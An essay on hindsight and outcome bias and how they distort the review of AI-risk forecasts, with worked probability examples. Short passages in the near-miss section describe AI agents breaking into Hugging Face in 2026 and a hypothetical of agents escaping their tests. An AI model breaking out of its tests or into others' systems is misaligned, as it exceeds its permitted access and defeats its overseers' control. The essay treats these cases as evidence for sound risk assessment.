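Forgetting a surprise makes it harder to prepare for the next one. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine someone who gave an event a 30% chance, later remembers giving it 50%, and resolves to be ready for anything with a 50% chance. He will be unprepared again when the next event he rates at 30% happens. Similarly, a company that had rated a disaster at 1% but remembered rating it at 20% might strengthen its defences against the dangers it now rates at 20% and do nothing about the others it rates at 1%.

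Making a forecast doesn't seem to protect people's memory of it from bias. Students who had missed the first session tried to work out afterwards what they would have said, and their answers showed about the same bias as those of students who had given figures in advance. A forecaster therefore needs a written record, however carefully she thought about her forecast at the time.

### An operation with an 8% risk of death

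A reviewer who has a complete and accurate record of a forecast can still judge it unfairly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had heart pain that had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate.

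On these figures the decision was reasonable. Even if the life expectancy of 70 applies only to those who survive the operation, the average with surgery is 0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 55, or 68.8 years, compared with 65 without it. The students rated the decision at 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.7 points. The students had all the information the physician had, so they could not have learned anything about his reasoning from the death. Those Baron and Hershey asked agreed that outcomes should not count.

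*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read about only one outcome. The effect was larger than in the original study. Evaluations of the decision differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations between people who read about a success and people who read about a failure, depending on whether the physician or the patient had decided. Even among people who said that the outcome should not matter, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations.

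People also judge a choice by how the rejected option turned out. Baron and Hershey described monetary gambles to people, who judged a choice to be better if the option the gambler had turned down then did badly. A company that delays an AI model might likewise look wise if a competitor that didn't delay has an accident, and timid if the competitor has none.

An outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept that someone who knows only that a space shuttle was lost may reasonably suspect a bad decision. Similarly, a reviewer who knows only that a company's model caused a disaster should lower her opinion of the company. Once she has read the company's files, she should give the outcome much less weight.

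### How strong is hindsight bias?

Two meta-analyses found that knowing the outcome has a modest effect on people's estimates. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the estimates people gave, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't.

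Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had different results. According to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, Chen and colleagues found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people in 2021. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons.

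The bias is therefore real on average but far from universal, so accusing a critic of hindsight is not enough to dismiss them. Some people who say after a disaster that the evidence had been strong will be right, and they can show it with documents from before the event.

### "I knew it would happen"

In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) divide the bias into three parts: a false memory of the forecast ("I said it would happen"), a belief that the event was inevitable ("it had to happen"), and a belief that one could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). Someone can have one without the others. A reviewer with the original forecast in front of her can't misremember it, but may still think that the disaster was inevitable and that any competent person would have foreseen it.

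False memories arise partly because new information strengthens whatever agrees with it. Outcomes seem inevitable once people can explain them, because a story in which each event leads to the next makes it hard to see where things could have gone differently. Better stories produce stronger bias. A surprising event can therefore produce more hindsight bias than an expected one if people find an explanation for it. An AI catastrophe would surprise many people, and investigators would work hard to explain it.

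Roese and Vohs give the example of a physician who overlooks a tumour in an X-ray that looks normal. A later X-ray shows the tumour clearly, and a second physician, who has seen the later X-ray, testifies that the first should have noticed the tumour. Investigators of an AI disaster would be in the second physician's position. If they knew which odd behaviour had come before the disaster, they could quickly find earlier instances in old test logs. But the testers would have had to pick that behaviour out from thousands of other oddities that led to nothing.

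After Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, people also blamed the naval commander, Admiral Kimmel, for missing signals that had been buried in noise. In *Hindsight bias*, a chapter of his *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff credits the historian Roberta Wohlstetter with showing this. She wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear".

Self-interest affects who claims to have foreseen a failure. People who had some control over it tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, which protects them from blame, while bystanders tend to say that they saw it coming, which makes them look perceptive. After an AI disaster, developers would have a motive to understate how predictable it was, and commentators would have a motive to overstate it, so a reviewer shouldn't take either group's recollections at face value.

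People can learn from an outcome without being biased by it. Fischhoff and Beyth describe an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, the probability of blue on the next draw is 50%. If that ball is blue, the probability of blue on the following draw should rise (to 57% by Laplace's rule), but 50% was the right forecast after four draws. Likewise, a disaster should raise forecasts of the next disaster, and a reviewer errs only if she blames earlier forecasters for not using the higher figure.

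### Which remedies work?

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own retrospective, reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against it either. The 1991 analysis found less bias among experts, but the 2004 analysis, which included more studies of expertise and defined it more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

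According to Roese and Vohs, the remedy for hindsight bias with the most consistent support is to explain how things could have turned out differently. In one experiment, physicians who had to give a reason for each of several possible diagnoses showed less bias about the correct one, though they still showed some. Two or three alternatives are easy to think of, but someone who struggles to find ten may conclude from the difficulty that no other outcome was possible.

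After an AI catastrophe, a reviewer could describe two or three ways the same evidence might have led to nothing or, after a quiet decade, two or three ways the same policies might have ended in disaster.

Dated forecasts remove the need to rely on memory and stop forecasters from quietly changing the event or the deadline. But a probability alone doesn't show how a forecaster weighed the evidence, and Fischhoff's students changed the weight they gave to facts as well as their probabilities. A useful record therefore also lists the evidence she relied on and the warning signs she considered and dismissed, with her reasons. A reviewer can then judge her reason for dismissing a sign that turned out to matter, without having to guess what it was.

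After a smaller accident, a company could copy Fischhoff's design by giving the case file to experts who don't know the outcome, mixed with files from cases that ended well. If these experts also rate the risk as low, the original forecaster probably didn't overlook anything obvious. Nobody could do this after a catastrophe that every expert had lived through.

### Incidents that did little harm

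Baron and Hershey remark that governments rarely set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turn out well. A near miss, in which only luck prevented a disaster, can therefore go unexamined. In experiments by the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people who learned of a near miss judged the decision behind it more favourably than people who learned of a failure. Those who learned of a near miss also took more risk afterwards.

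People reading about AI incidents could make the same mistake. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, nobody died, and someone who judges by results might conclude that such incidents are harmless. The little harm it did does suggest that such incidents are less dangerous than people thought, but the fact that it happened also suggests they are more common. Estimates of the overall risk could therefore rise or fall.

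Suppose a reviewer thinks AI agents escape from their tests in either 1% or 20% of years, and considers the two figures equally likely. She also thinks escapes do serious harm either never or 30% of the time, again with equal probability. Averaging each pair, she puts the risk of serious harm in the coming year at 10.5% × 15%, or about 1.6%. Then some agents escape and do no serious harm. Her probability of an escape in the next year rises to 19%, while her probability that an escape does serious harm falls only from 15% to 12%. Her estimate of the overall risk is now about 2.4%, roughly 50% higher than before the incident.

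If she had been sure all along that escapes happen in 20% of years, the same incident would have lowered her estimate of the risk from 3% to about 2.5%. An incident can therefore reassure people who already expected incidents and alarm everyone else, without either group making a mistake.

The reason the damage was limited also matters. If a safeguard stopped the agents, it might stop the next ones. If the agents could have done far more harm but had no reason to, the good outcome is weak evidence about how agents with different aims would behave.

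### One event, two forecasters

Suppose forecaster A gives an event 1% and forecaster B gives it 20%. If it happens, the evidence favours B by 20 to 1, because the event was twenty times as probable on her figure. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours A by only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24 to 1. It takes about 14 non-events to offset one event:

*ln 20 ÷ ln 1.2375 ≈ 14.1*

The table assumes that A and B gave these figures for a series of independent risks, that one of them is right, and that a reviewer starts with no opinion about which.

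| Outcomes so far | Probability that B's figure is right |
|---|---|
| One event | 95% |
| One non-event | 45% |
| Five non-events | 26% |
| 14 non-events | 5% |
| 14 non-events, then one event | 50% |

If A and B each forecast the probability of a catastrophe at any time from 2027 to 2040, 14 years without one count as a single test of each forecast, not 14 independent tests. The absence of a catastrophe by the end of 2040 would favour A by 1.24 to 1 in total. Halfway through the period, the factor would be only about 1.1 if B had spread her 20% evenly over the years, and almost exactly 1 if she expected the danger to begin in the late 2030s.

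B might instead have forecast a 20% risk for every single year. Then each quiet year favours A by 1.24 to 1, and after 14 of them B's annual forecasts look very poor. Forecasts of 14 unrelated risks would have tested 14 separate judgements, but B may have made one mistake 14 times, for example by believing that AI systems were already dangerously capable when they weren't. In that case, the quiet years are strong evidence against her view of when the danger begins, but almost no evidence against her view of what happens afterwards.

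### After a disaster, and while there is none

If a catastrophe happened, A's 1% forecast would look foolish. It might still have been sound on the evidence A had, but hindsight and outcome bias would both lead reviewers to judge it more harshly than the evidence supports. Courts would be prone to the same biases. In many countries they must judge defendants only by what they could reasonably have known, but Roese and Vohs report that hindsight has affected such judgements in many experiments.

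Vague warnings would gain the most from hindsight. Jacob Coxon attributed to AI developers the belief that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That wording is as consistent with a probability of 1% as with one of 50%, so no likelihood ratio can be calculated for it. After a catastrophe in 2029, many readers would remember his statement as an exact prediction and would tend to forget warnings that had named other dates or dangers. If a hundred people each warn of a different disaster, one of them may be right by luck.

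As long as no catastrophe happens, high forecasts look refuted, even if they prompted the precautions that prevented one. The higher the forecast, the more a period without catastrophe counts against it. Fischhoff observed that nobody can disprove a claim that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7%, or a claim that it was 98.6%. But the absence of nuclear war in that decade favours the 7% forecast over the 98.6% forecast by 0.93/0.014, or about 66 to 1. It would favour the 7% forecast over a 20% forecast by only about 1.16 to 1. People who mock every failed warning treat the 20% and 98.6% forecasts alike.

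Outcome bias can also make reckless decisions look good when no disaster follows. If a company releases a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, there is a 95% chance that it won't cause one, and people may then judge the release to have been a sound decision.

People can review a forecast of extinction only if extinction didn't happen. If B's 20% is correct, there is an 80% chance that somebody will survive to compare the two forecasts, and any survivor will find that the outcome favoured A. Extinction would favour B by 20 to 1, but nobody would be left to calculate it. Philosophers dispute whether survivors should correct for this when they estimate the danger. Either way, a forecaster who cares how later reviewers will rate her has a reason to give extinction a lower probability than she believes. The incentive is much weaker for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, because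 most of the people who heard her forecast would still be alive to hold it against her.
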